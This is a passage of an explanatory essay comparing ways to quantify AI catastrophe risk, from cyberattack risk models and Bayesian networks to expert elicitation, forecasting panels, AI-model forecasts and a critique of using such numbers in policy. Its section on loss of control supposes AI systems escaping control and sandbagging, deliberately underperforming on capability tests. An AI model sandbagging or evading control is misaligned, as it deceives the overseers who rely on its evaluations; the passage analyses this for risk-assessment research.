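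| 95th percentile | $236 million | $567 million |
| Probability of more than $500 million | 0.1% | 10% |

The two columns have the same median and similar means, but the probability of a very bad result differs by a factor of 100, even though each step has the same range of values in both. To estimate the probability of the worst outcomes, a modeller has to estimate how the uncertainties are connected, and experts don't provide that information when they give a separate range for each step.

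### What the method found about cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It measured all harm in dollars and took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Its indicators were two benchmarks of 40 hacking tasks each. It compared a world without useful AI, one where attackers have the best systems of October 2025, and one where they have a system that can solve every task on both benchmarks.

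In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 raised the estimated risk above the baseline. A system that had mastered both benchmarks would raise it further. Amateur phishing showed the largest increase from existing systems, but in the models AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. No single factor dominated across the scenarios. In some, AI brought in more attackers, and in others it made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

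The source of the inputs limits how far these results can be trusted. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different security specialists, and one human expert reviewed the answers. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied together. If three quantities are each half as large, their product is one-eighth as large. The human experts' answers implied a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts' answers did, by more than a factor of ten in some comparisons.

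In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, existing AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts explained that unreliable tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. But part of the fall is a product of the arithmetic. For quantities, the method uses a curve whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6.

A curve that runs from 10 to 90 attacks, with its peak, the best guess, at 20, has a mean of 30. Narrowing the range to between 15 and 25 while keeping the peak at 20 lowers the mean to 20. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so estimated risk could fall by a third, as in this example, without any change in the best guess.

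Murray and colleagues report this problem and advise against using their exact figures for decisions. But it also shows an advantage of explicit models, because the team could trace the strange result to particular inputs. That would have been impossible if an expert had simply said that AI makes espionage less dangerous.

### Why regulators want risk models

Laws and official codes have begun to require assessments of this kind, although researchers do not yet agree on how to make them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but does not define the term. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus among researchers on what those methods are. California's law SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI to assess catastrophic risks, defined as risks that could contribute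 to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

That definition sets the size of the harm, but not how likely it must be before a company has to act. Aviation rules set both. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. A comparable rule for AI might allow a developer no more than a 0.1% chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills over 50 people. Nobody could enforce such a rule without a way to calculate the probability.

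AI companies' safety frameworks mostly set limits on what a system can do. For example, a company might promise extra safeguards once a system gives attackers "meaningful" help. Murray and colleagues object that such frameworks never measure the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. A few companies have used numbers. An early OpenAI framework proposed treating a system as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key hacking tasks, but OpenAI later dropped that criterion.

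### Networks that test a threshold

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks to decide whether a risk has become intolerable. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each point stands for something uncertain, such as the skill of an AI system or the strength of a defence, and arrows show which points affect which others. Each point has a table of probabilities that depend on the points affecting it. New evidence about one point can therefore be used to update the probabilities of the others.

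A small network with invented numbers might have three points: whether an AI system is highly skilled at hacking, the result of a test, and whether the risk has crossed a threshold. Say there is a 30% chance that the system is highly skilled. The risk crosses the threshold with probability 40% if it is and 5% if it is not. The overall probability is

0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5% = 15.5%.

The system then passes a test that 80% of highly skilled systems and 20% of other systems pass. This raises the probability that it is highly skilled to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%, and the probability that the risk has crossed the threshold to about 27%. The network specifies in advance how far each test result should move the estimate. Users can also work backwards from a crossed threshold to its likely causes, or ask which defence would lower the probability most.

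Jackson and colleagues prefer these networks to fault trees, which they consider too static, and to Monte Carlo simulations, which they say typically need large historical data sets. SaferAI's method is closer to theirs than this suggests, because it also arranges its parameters in a Bayesian network, then runs a Monte Carlo simulation on it with experts' judgements in place of missing records. The bigger difference is that SaferAI models one attack step by step, while the Berkeley researchers want to represent the wider conditions that make attacks more or less dangerous, including defences.

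In these networks, a yes-or-no variable that depends on three others needs 8 conditional probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. The researchers expect early networks to be small or medium-sized and to address narrow questions. They offer the approach as a proposal for others to develop and illustrate it with phishing. They point out that no network can determine how much risk people should have to accept, especially when someone else chose the risk for them.

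### Bands instead of exact probabilities

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone can give exact probabilities for unprecedented events. Their method asks assessors to place the likelihood and severity of each scenario in broad bands, which may span a factor of ten, and to record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook then combines the results into a report card. To estimate likelihood, assessors can multiply the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone would then misuse it, and the probability that the misuse would cause harm.

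Wisakanto and colleagues prioritize covering many risks over analysing a few in detail, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Assessors using their method go through an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and other resources, and the parts of society it could affect. They imagine each item in turn at the highest level plausible for that system, with everything else unchanged, and ask what harm becomes possible. They trace paths forward from the system to the harm, as in an event tree, and backward from the harm, as in a fault tree. They also consider both the harm a system could cause by being very good at something and the harm it could cause by making mistakes.

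A method that produced bands spanning a factor of ten would still resolve much of the disagreement among Carlsmith's reviewers, whose estimates differed by much more than that. But the bands widen when an assessor multiplies them, so three probabilities that are each uncertain by a factor of ten give a product that is uncertain by a factor of up to a thousand. And a regulator can't use a band from 0.1% to 1% to decide whether a company has stayed below 0.5%.

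### Limits of the models

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* grew out of a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Developers of all three methods helped write it, so its criticisms come largely from people who want such models to succeed.

Most current models assume that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. As the worked example shows, ignoring such links can make a very bad outcome look a hundred times less likely than it is. But estimating them takes a lot of work, because five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45. The estimates would also be uncertain and might add more error than they remove.

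SaferAI's modellers deal with part of this. They estimate each step assuming the previous one succeeded, and they tie the parameters to benchmark results, which accounts for some of what the steps have in common. They also take all the values in each run of the simulation from a single expert, so if an expert is pessimistic about everything, that pessimism affects every step in the run. The Analytica version of Carlsmith's argument doesn't do this, because it fits each question separately. However, SaferAI's modellers still draw the parameters separately within one expert's answers, and they leave out the likelihood that a higher chance of success would attract more attackers. They say they made these choices to keep the models simple.

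The models are also static. Each one represents a typical attack on a typical target, although real attackers and defenders respond to each other, sometimes within hours. The cyber models leave out improvements in defences, which Murray and colleagues justify by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. A standard Bayesian network has no loops, so it can't show how an attack prompts a defence that then changes the attack. Modellers could add time steps or simulate the two sides as interacting agents, but either approach requires many more parameters. Updating the models often would be simpler, but workshop participants doubted that the field has enough people and money to keep up.

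Coverage is a third difficulty. Nine scenarios are a small part of cybercrime, which is itself a small part of what AI could affect, so many of the workshop's participants thought that current totals may be lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high but not that it is acceptably low, which a regulator needs to know before approving a system. Murray and colleagues accept that they gave up breadth for detail, but argue that entirely new kinds of attack probably make up a small share of the risk over the next 12 months, the period they model. This argument is reasonable for ordinary crime but weak for catastrophes, which are likely to involve something new.

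The sum of a few scenarios may not even be a lower bound on the total risk, because the estimates for those scenarios may be too high. The cyber models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders do not adapt, and both assumptions raise the estimates. Other choices lower them. Experts give a range around an average, which tends to leave out rare and enormous losses, and the simulated experts were more cautious than the human ones. Nobody knows whether the errors that raise the estimates are larger than those that lower them.

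The last of these problems is that a model can be more detailed than the data support. A model with dozens of parameters looks more precise than one with four, but if each parameter is a guess, the extra detail mostly adds more chances for error. Workshop participants were sceptical that the available evidence justifies very complex models. SaferAI's rules for when to stop splitting address this problem, but they depend on the modellers' judgement of what an expert can estimate.

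Jackson and colleagues suggest building several imperfect models with different assumptions and comparing them, as climate scientists and weather forecasters do. If the models ranked safeguards in the same order, a government could choose one without settling how large the total risk is. If they did not, it would learn which assumptions affected the ranking.

### Loss of control

Murray and colleagues believe that their method also suits scenarios in which AI systems escape human control, because these involve an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. As of December 2025, they had tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Biological attacks fall between these two cases. Their rarity in recent years puts an upper limit on the baseline, and the researcher Luca Righetti has estimated how much a given improvement in amateurs' laboratory skills would raise the chance of a deliberately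 caused epidemic.

The third step of the method doesn't work for loss of control. A world without AI has no AI takeovers, so the baseline is zero and AI's effect can't be expressed as a multiple of it. Murray and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem in their cyber work. They note that when a type of attack has never happened, modellers must choose absolute numbers for the attackers and their attempts, rather than judge how much AI would change known numbers. For a takeover scenario, modellers would have to estimate how many AI systems will try to escape control each year, how often each will try and how much harm a success would do.

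The steps are also harder to specify for loss of control, which has no equivalent of cybersecurity's shared catalogue of tactics drawn from real attacks. Wisakanto and colleagues include loss of control among the hazards in their framework and suggest evidence that could inform parts of it, such as experiments on AI systems that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. Such experiments might show how often a misaligned system gets past a particular safeguard, but not how often developers will create one by accident. For now, most inputs to a detailed takeover model would be opinions, which is also the main weakness of Carlsmith's six premises.

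The indicators could also fail. Benchmarks are a reasonable guide to what a criminal could do with an AI system, because the system has no stake in the result. But a system that wanted to avoid human control might deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Every parameter based on those tests would then be too low at once, just as the flood disables both the grid and the generator. Murray and colleagues expect that if a model included the probability of such hidden ability, it would outweigh every other parameter. Using language models as simulated experts adds another risk, because a system of the kind being assessed would help estimate how dangerous it is.

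## The case for pooling the judgement of experts and tested forecasters

Carlsmith's premises and SaferAI's attack models both depend on judgement where records are lacking. A third approach, structured expert elicitation, tries to improve that judgement by controlling who answers, what they see beforehand and how an organiser combines their answers. Researchers have used it to estimate the sources of foodborne disease, the contribution of ice sheets to sea-level rise and the condition of coral reefs when decisions could not wait for better data.

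### How structured elicitation works

*The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour* describes the Delphi method, in which experts first give their estimates individually. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, the experts revise their estimates, and after one or more further rounds the organiser combines the final answers mathematically. The estimates are anonymous, so a senior or forceful member has less influence on the others. The 2025 study of 272 experts that ranked 24 AI risks used this method.

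The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer variant with a moderated discussion between two rounds of private estimates. Each step is meant to address a known source of error.

| Step | What happens | What it is meant to cure |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit | Organisers invite a varied group, including anyone who knows enough to understand the questions | Reliance on credentials, which predict accuracy poorly |
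| Investigate | Each person privately gives a low value, a high value, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lies in the range | Overconfidence, and copying other people's answers |
| Discuss | A facilitator shows all the estimates without names and asks people at both extremes for their reasons | Misread questions and missing evidence |
| Estimate | Each person privately gives a second set of answers | Pressure to reach a consensus |
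| Aggregate | The organisers combine the second answers by a formula | Bargaining over the final number |

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming, Walshe and colleagues tested the protocol by asking 76 people, randomly assigned to eight groups, to predict conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of a coral-eating starfish. Later measurements answered 13 of the 14 questions. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and the best forecasters were not among the people colleagues had recommended.

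After the discussion, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups' 80% ranges contained the true value 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% of the time after it. Some of the gain came from correcting mistakes. One participant had predicted 60 starfish per two-minute survey and cut this to 0.6 during the discussion; the true figure was 0.14. However, the experiment had no control group that revised its answers without talking, so part of the improvement might have come simply from taking a second look.

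Roger Cooke's classical model goes further and gives some experts more weight than others. The experts answer test questions from their own field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know. For each quantity they give three values, such as those they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If an expert does this for 20 quantities, about 18 of the true values should fall between the outer two. An expert with eight misses is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated one would miss eight or more only about once in 2,400 such tests. The model multiplies a score for this kind of statistical accuracy by a score for informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. The product is the expert's weight on the questions that matter, and *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) notes that experts below a chosen threshold get no weight.

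Testing experts is worthwhile. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, examined 33 applications of the model and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Weighting experts by their test performance produced a more accurate and more informative combined judgement than weighting them equally.

Early evidence for the weights was weaker than it looked. Cooke and Louis Goossens reported that weighting beat simple averaging in 44 of 45 cases, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that they judged the result by the model's own formula, on the same questions that had set the weights. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”* describes a fairer test on 62 studies. Eggstaff and colleagues set the weights on some of the test questions and scored them on the rest, repeating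 this for every possible split. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) concludes from cross-validation studies like this one that performance weights improve accuracy and calibration.

Much of the benefit may come simply from asking experts for ranges. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared ways of pooling forecasts using data from 530 experts. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights improved the forecasts by 46% over pooling their best guesses. Adding performance weights raised the improvement to 65%.

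None of this carries over easily to AI catastrophe. Hanea and colleagues stress that the favourable results concern measurable quantities, and that scoring people reliably on the probabilities of events takes far more test questions. We can measure how far an expert's temperature estimate was from the true value, but an event either happens or does not. Test questions should also come from the same field as the real ones, and there are no past AI takeovers to draw them from. An organiser could test people on AI progress or cybercrime instead, but would have to assume that skill in those areas extends to catastrophe.

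### Choosing a rule for combining forecasts

When organisers don't weight forecasters by performance, they usually take the mean, the median or the geometric mean of odds. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* used the geometric mean of odds to get its headline figure of 1.6%. Suppose five forecasters give an AI catastrophe probabilities of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 40%.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
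|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 40% | 9.3% | 1% | 1.7% |
| Highest raised from 40% to 80% | 17.3% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Lowest cut from 0.1% to 0.001% | 9.3% | 1% | 0.7% |

The same five opinions give a combined probability of 1% or 9.3%, depending on the rule used to combine them. The mean depends mostly on the most pessimistic forecaster, and barely changes whether the optimist says one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both extremes, and a single answer of zero would make it zero. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outer answers are, which protects it from careless answers but also discards whatever the pessimist may know that the others do not.

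Hanea and colleagues compared up to 21 rules for combining forecasts on three sets of forecasts, one about whether published findings would replicate and two about world events. In each set, the simple mean was among the worst rules on at least two of four measures, and the median was among the worst on at least one. An "extremised" mean, which moves the average away from 50%, performed best overall. The reasoning is that if several people hold different evidence pointing the same way, the group should be more confident than its average member. But the differences in accuracy were small. On the larger set of world events, all the rules tested had Brier scores between 0.06 and 0.08.

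Extremising would be reckless for a rare catastrophe. The researchers tuned its strength on forecasts whose outcomes they knew, and they warn that it works only when the average is usually on the right side of 50%. The version they tuned to the replication forecasts would turn the table's mean of 9.3% into about 0.006%. The events in their three sets happened between 19% and 52% of the time, so the comparison offers little guidance on pooling opinions about an event with a probability of 1% or less.

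### The tournament of 2022

Forecasting Research Institute applied these ideas to catastrophic risks in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in various risks. Over four stages they made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and revised both in teams, with prizes for reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

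| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused global catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI-caused global catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI-caused extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI-caused extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

"Extinction" here includes a fall in the human population below 5,000. The experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was almost six times the superforecasters', and months of discussion did not close the gap. Sceptics in the teams argued that killing people in remote places would be very hard and bring an AI system little benefit. Others replied that AI could use many means, from engineered diseases to attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once.

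The superforecasters' numbers were low partly because they doubted that AGI would arrive by 2070. In a survey after the tournament, they raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume that it would, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The tournament forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award the prizes, so they used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those whose predictions were most accurate scored highest. The highest scorers in both groups tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of AI experts, the median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 3%, a quarter of the median for all AI experts.

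This would favour the lower numbers if people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting events decades away. There is some evidence of this link for short-range questions, but none for long-range ones. Also, the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting one another. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters may know each other's views because they belong to a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts.

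The two groups disagreed less about what to do. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different catastrophes, both gave the largest share to preventing AI catastrophes. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI, perhaps because they considered work on AI short of money.

### The expert panel of 2026

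The institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose 0.3% estimate for a global catastrophe by 2030 was contrasted with Hubinger's number in the September dispute. Every month, LEAP surveys AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Many of the same people answer each time, so it can track changes in their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that between summer 2025 and spring 2026, both the experts and the superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by 2040, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect. In the 2022 tournament, they had been more sceptical than the experts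 about fast progress.

The ninth survey, or wave, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about catastrophes. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In its rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's probabilities for an AI-caused global catastrophe. The last row was not part of the survey and shows the weight on rapid progress that would make the other three rows consistent.

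| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Implied weight on rapid progress | 24% | 25% | 38% |

The overall figures for 2050 and 2100 are less than half the AI experts' medians from 2022. The tournament and the panel recruited different people, so the drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

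The experts also attribute a larger share of catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute divided each respondent's estimate of AI risk by their estimate of all catastrophic risk this century. The median ratio was about two-thirds if progress is rapid and 30% if it is slow. Some respondents thought AI would by then contribute to almost any catastrophe, while others still saw large dangers that do not depend on it.

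The panel thought much smaller disasters were likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. The experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, which implies a chance of about 31% by that date. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

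A median doesn't show how unsure the panel is. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which analyses the project's earlier questions, about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even so, the great majority of their forecasts were far below what AI company leaders predicted.

### Do the panel's numbers fit together?

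For a coherent person, the overall and conditional probabilities together imply a weight on rapid progress. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, that weight, *w*, would be

*w* = (overall − slow) / (rapid − slow).

For 2030 this gives (0.3 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08), or 24%. The same calculation gives 25% for 2050 and 38% for 2100. Both scenarios describe progress up to 2030, so the weight a person gives them shouldn't depend on the date in the catastrophe question. The 2100 figures seem inconsistent with the others.

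The mismatch is less serious than it seems, because the calculation leaves out LEAP's scenario of moderate progress. If moderate progress is at least as dangerous as slow progress, it accounts for some of the overall risk, which leaves less to attribute to rapid progress. The three weights are therefore upper limits, and any weight up to 24% is within all of them.

The panel's weights can help to test whether its forecasts are consistent. *Introducing LEAP* reported that in 2025 the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, leaving 49% for moderate progress. With those weights, the overall medians imply a catastrophe risk under moderate progress of 0.1% by 2030, 1.2% by 2050 and 4.4% by 2100. Each figure lies between those for slow and rapid progress, so a single person could hold all these views without contradiction.

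These estimates are only narrowly consistent, however. If rapid progress were 35% likely, that scenario alone would contribute 0.35% by 2030, more than the overall 0.3%, and the panel's expectations of AI have risen since 2025. A commenter on the announcement also questioned the 23%, objecting that the survey had asked what share of the panel would eventually pick each scenario as the best match to reality, which is not the same as the scenario's probability.

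Medians make the test rougher still, because a group's medians can be inconsistent even if every member's answers are coherent. Suppose three people consider only slow and rapid progress, and think each 50% likely. Their risk estimates under slow and rapid progress are 1% and 2% for the first, 1% and 20% for the second, and 4% and 5% for the third, so their overall estimates are 1.5%, 10.5% and 4.5%. The group's medians are 1% for slow progress, 5% for rapid progress and 4.5% overall. Putting these into the formula gives a weight of 88% on rapid progress, although all three people think it 50% likely. Checking coherence properly requires applying the formula to each respondent's answers separately.

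### Forecasts by AI models

On 11 September 2026, the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. It reports the median forecast of the four models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. No more than one model can come from each family. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

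| | AIRO: caused by AI | LEAP experts: caused by AI | AIRO: any cause | LEAP experts: any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

For 2050, the models' median for AI-caused catastrophe is three times the experts'. Subtracting the AI median from the median for all causes leaves 2.5% for the models and 2.2% for the experts. This method is only approximate, but it suggests that the models and the experts roughly agree about other dangers and disagree about AI.

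The models' forecasts for 2050 also differ by a factor of five, from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The choice of pooling rule matters little in this case, because the mean would be 5.25%, but the choice of models could matter a great deal. For example, anyone who consulted only Opus 5 would conclude that the experts were slightly too pessimistic.

Automation lets the Forecasting Research Institute ask models about many outcomes and dates, and repeat the exercise as news arrives. The dashboard covers epidemics, cyber incidents and misalignment incidents at several levels of severity, for example 100,000 deaths or an equivalent $220 billion in damage. It also shows how the forecast risk changes with AI capability. The models' median forecast for the best score on the capabilities index in March 2027 was 176. When each model instead assumed a higher score, one it gave only a 25% chance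 of being exceeded, its probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4.

The main reason to take such forecasts seriously is ForecastBench, the institute's test of AI systems against superforecasters. Some of its questions come automatically from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and similar platforms. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* found superforecasters modestly ahead when GPT-4.5 was the best model. By July 2026, several systems had probably caught up, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It ranked above the superforecasters'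 median on the market questions.

Parity here means that the test found no statistically significant difference. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, so a gap of that size would not be unusual if the two were equally accurate. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute used a statistical extrapolation to compare them with systems answering different questions two years later. It acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable over time.

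Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although experiments show that teams of forecasters beat individuals. Good Judgment also suspects that the AI systems lean on market prices, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they had received, and that none clearly beat it. This count includes the superforecasters' median, so the result doesn't show that people forecast better than AI systems. But an AI system that does well by following a good market price has no comparable price to follow for a catastrophe in 2050.

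Later results favour AI forecasters. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reported that in early September AI models took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to humans and AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. However, the leaders are mostly specialised systems, and general models like those on the dashboard are about six months behind.

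About a year earlier, the institute had found AI models significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, and experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought the models were still behind top superforecasters. When researchers tell a model to assume fast AI progress, it tends to raise all its AI-related estimates without working out what would follow. The dashboard's link between capability and risk therefore deserves less trust than its record on ordinary questions might suggest.

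### What pooling can and cannot correct

A government that wants to account for AI risk has to rely on somebody's opinion, and the reef experiment shows how hard it is to pick the best expert in advance. A pooled estimate avoids that choice. It also draws on people whose jobs and reputations don't depend on one answer, and lets them consider routes to catastrophe that a list of premises or a model of one attack would miss. Repeated surveys show when opinion shifts and what evidence shifted it. Even some sceptics value the exercise. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* mentions that Narayanan advises LEAP and thinks it extremely valuable, though he rejects probabilities of extinction.

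But averaging removes only the errors that people do not share. Suppose that all forecasters have errors of the same typical size *s*, and that the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. The variance of the error in the average of *n* forecasts is then

*s*² × [*r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*].

If forecasters' errors are unrelated, the average of a hundred forecasts has a typical error one-tenth as large as one person's. If the correlation is 0.5, the typical error is still 71% as large, and adding thousands more people would hardly reduce it. Forecasters who read the same essays and reason from the same past cases may well have errors this correlated, and four AI models trained on much of the same text probably do too. Extreme errors cause a separate problem. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts' single-number forecasts sometimes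 miss by so much that their average may never stabilise, however many people take part.

Shared error is especially worrying for AI because good forecasters have repeatedly made the same mistake about it. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on political and economic questions over short periods. They usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little for the current case. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one before the year ended. Some experts treat these misses as one large error that affected many related questions, and expect it to shrink. Others suspect that starting from past frequencies is the wrong method for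 AI.

Conditional forecasts can partly correct a panel's errors. A reader who thinks the panel underestimates the chance of rapid AI progress can raise that probability and keep the panel's conditional estimates. This does not correct errors in the estimates for rapid progress, which concern a world no forecaster has seen.

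## The case that no method gives numbers fit for public policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should disregard every probability of human extinction from AI, however many forecasters endorse it. In their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Nobody would act on that number without seeing their evidence, and they want policymakers to treat AI forecasts the same way.

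The argument starts from the premise that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, officials who act on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public, especially when the policy imposes large and unequal burdens. One example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would require the people and companies that benefit from open models to make a sacrifice because of a speculative risk.

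This premise also limits the argument. Companies and other private decision-makers owe the public no such explanation, so Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind them using these forecasts. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise either. In the preface to the 2026 republication, they call numerical forecasts good in general (Narayanan advises the LEAP panel) and don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead. They also think forecasts of AI milestones have a role in policy, because forecasters can build a track record on those.

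### Three ways to persuade a sceptic

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, forecasters can defend a probability by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by asking others to trust their judgement.

Induction needs a reference class, a set of similar past events. Philip Tetlock, whose research produced the idea of superforecasting, argues that even events that look unique belong to such a class. No country had left the euro when people asked in 2015 whether Greece would, but a forecaster could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for geopolitics. They think extinction through AI is much less like anything in the past, and that the proposed classes provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A reader of their blog, AI as Normal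 Technology, suggested another class, meetings between peoples with very unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. That class suggests a high risk, while the industrial revolution suggests a low one, so the estimate depends largely on which class the forecaster chooses.

Astronomers can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have a theory to work from. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency lets them estimate how often much larger ones occur. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests. AI has no comparable theory, because the main unknowns are technological progress and governance. Some researchers estimate the computing power that AGI would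 need by assuming that it matches the human brain's. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this approach far shakier than the asteroid model, and it doesn't address whether AGI could be controlled.

Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only offer a judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. The forecasters' written reasons were mostly speculation, such as that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

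Forecasters' past success on other questions does not justify trusting their estimates of AI catastrophe, just as an excellent record on elections would be no reason to believe a prediction of an alien landing. Narayanan and Kapoor add a statistical argument. They compare a forecaster who always reports the true probability of an event with another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, and about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating small risks.

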